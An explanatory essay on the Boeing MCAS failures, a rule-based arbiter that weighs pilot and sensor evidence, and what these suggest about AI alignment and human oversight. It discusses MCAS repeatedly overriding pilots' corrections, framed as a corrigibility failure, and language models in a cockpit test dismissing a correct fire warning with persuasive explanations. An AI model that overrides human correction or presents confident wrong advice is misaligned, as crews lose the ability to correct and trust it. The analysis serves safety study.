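The original MCAS could keep commanding nose-down trim against the pilot, while the revised version lets the pilot overpower it. Curran and colleagues at the University of Michigan argue that neither the pilot nor the automated system should always have final authority, because either can be wrong. They wrote an arbiter that uses the evidence to decide which of the two to follow.

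The arbiter estimates the angle of attack in two ways, one based on the aircraft's motion through the air and the other on its lift. If the estimates agree, it compares them with the readings from the two vanes and discards any reading that does not match. MCAS then acts only if the remaining data show a stall. If no data remain, MCAS does nothing. People wrote all these rules, and no part of the arbiter learns.

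The researchers tested three versions of MCAS in a flight simulator with scripted pilots:

| Test | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | MCAS with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane reads too high for a long time | Crash | Safe | Safe |
| Both vanes read too high by similar amounts | Acts on the false angle | Acts on the false angle | Does not act |
| Pilot raises the nose to 50° and stalls | Recovers if the pilot reacts within 5.6 seconds | Within 3.9 seconds | Within about 5.6 seconds |

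The last row shows a drawback of limiting MCAS to one command. The FAA assumes that a pilot reacts to a major failure within three seconds, but its training handbook describes four seconds as common. With the revised MCAS, four seconds would be slightly too long. But few airline pilots will ever raise the nose to 50°, so preventing false commands probably matters far more.

The simulation probably makes the original MCAS look harder to survive than it was. The simulated pilot waits five seconds and then turns the trim wheel by hand at 3.5 turns per second. Undoing one MCAS command takes 45 turns, but the pilot has time for only 21 before the next command comes after 11 seconds. Real pilots had electric trim switches, and the Lion Air captain recovered more than 20 times in a row. The researchers also had to reconstruct Boeing's software from public information.

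The arbiter also depends on other sensors. If ice blocks the pitot tubes, the arbiter's two estimates may disagree, and MCAS will then stay off even in a real stall. Staying off is a reasonable default, but this dependence weakens the claim that the arbiter removes the single point of failure.

### What MCAS shows about AI

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers want, have drawn two different lessons from MCAS.

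One interpretation is that MCAS was not corrigible, the term researchers use for a system that lets people correct or stop it. A car's cruise control switches off when the driver brakes, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

The record supports part of this, since the trim switches stopped MCAS only temporarily and pulling the column did not stop it at all. But the cutout switches did stop it, and MCAS did nothing to prevent pilots from using them. MCAS had no information about what the pilots wanted. It repeated its command because a timer had run out, unlike a system that works out how to avoid being switched off.

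The other interpretation is that MCAS was aligned with its designers' goal of preventing stalls, but killed people because it acted on a false sensor reading. An AI system with good intentions could also kill people by acting on false data.

A rule that is right for accurate data can be deadly with false data. This argument doesn't depend on MCAS having beliefs or intentions. MCAS had neither, and only compared a number with a threshold. The argument would also apply to a learned system with excellent goals.

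A stronger objection to calling MCAS well-intentioned but misinformed is that the rule Boeing's engineers wrote did not match what they wanted. They did not want MCAS to push the nose down whenever one vane failed. The description also leaves out the decision to ignore the second vane, on the other side of the aircraft, even though vanes were known to fail.

The pilots' responses were evidence about the angle of attack, which both interpretations overlook. Suppose pilots oppose 90 percent of false nose-down commands and 20 percent of correct ones. Each time they oppose a command, the odds that it is false rise by a factor of 4.5. Five independent responses of this kind would raise the odds by a factor of about 1,800. One pilot's responses are not independent, and the pilot of Air France flight 447 kept raising the nose of a stalled aircraft, so a computer should not always defer to the pilot.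 But MCAS did not use the pilots' responses as evidence, even after more than 20 corrections in a row.

### Pilots as the last check

Letting pilots overrule a learned system is an attractive safeguard because they can look outside, remember that the aircraft was washed, or try a switch and see what happens. They also have their own lives at stake. But to overrule the system, they need time and some reason to doubt its output.

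A sudden handover can leave them with neither. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the school that operates the X-62A, told The Air Current that things still seem to get worse at first after the guard takes over, and that a pilot almost has to "take a breath". Gray expected such handovers, but an airline crew may meet its first one at night with several alarms sounding, as the crew of Air France flight 447 did.

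Experiments show that pilots can also rely too much on automated advice. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment in which airline pilots in a simulator received a false message about an engine fire. They generally shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Some later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how the form of advice affects pilots' performance. Twenty-seven pilots in three groups flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, one had a display that described the icing, and one had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with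 no aid, and those given instructions did worst.

This is a good reason to show pilots the readings ("left vane 27°, calculated angle 6°") before the instruction ("switch off the left unit"). They can then check the numbers before following an instruction that may be wrong.

Neither experiment involved a language model, which could add a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer. In the cockpit test described earlier, models dismissed a correct fire warning as probably latched. That sounds like something an experienced pilot might say, and a busy crew could easily accept it. An explanation could also help if it pointed to readings the crew could check in a few seconds.

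An example with invented figures shows how much protection the pilots might provide. Suppose a crew alone identifies the faulty sensor 80 percent of the time, and the learned system is right 95 percent of the time. When its advice is right, the crew reaches the right answer in 97 percent of cases. When it is wrong, the crew does so in only 30 percent. Together they are right

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 30% = 93.7%

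of the time. The advice is clearly worth having, but the pilots catch fewer than a third of the system's mistakes. If they also overrule it when it is right, as they do here in 3 percent of those cases, the combination can be slightly worse than the system alone.

Designers therefore cannot assume that a mistake on a display is harmless just because a pilot can ignore it. They would have to give airline crews both right and wrong advice in a simulator, without telling them which to expect, and count how often the crews notice the wrong advice.
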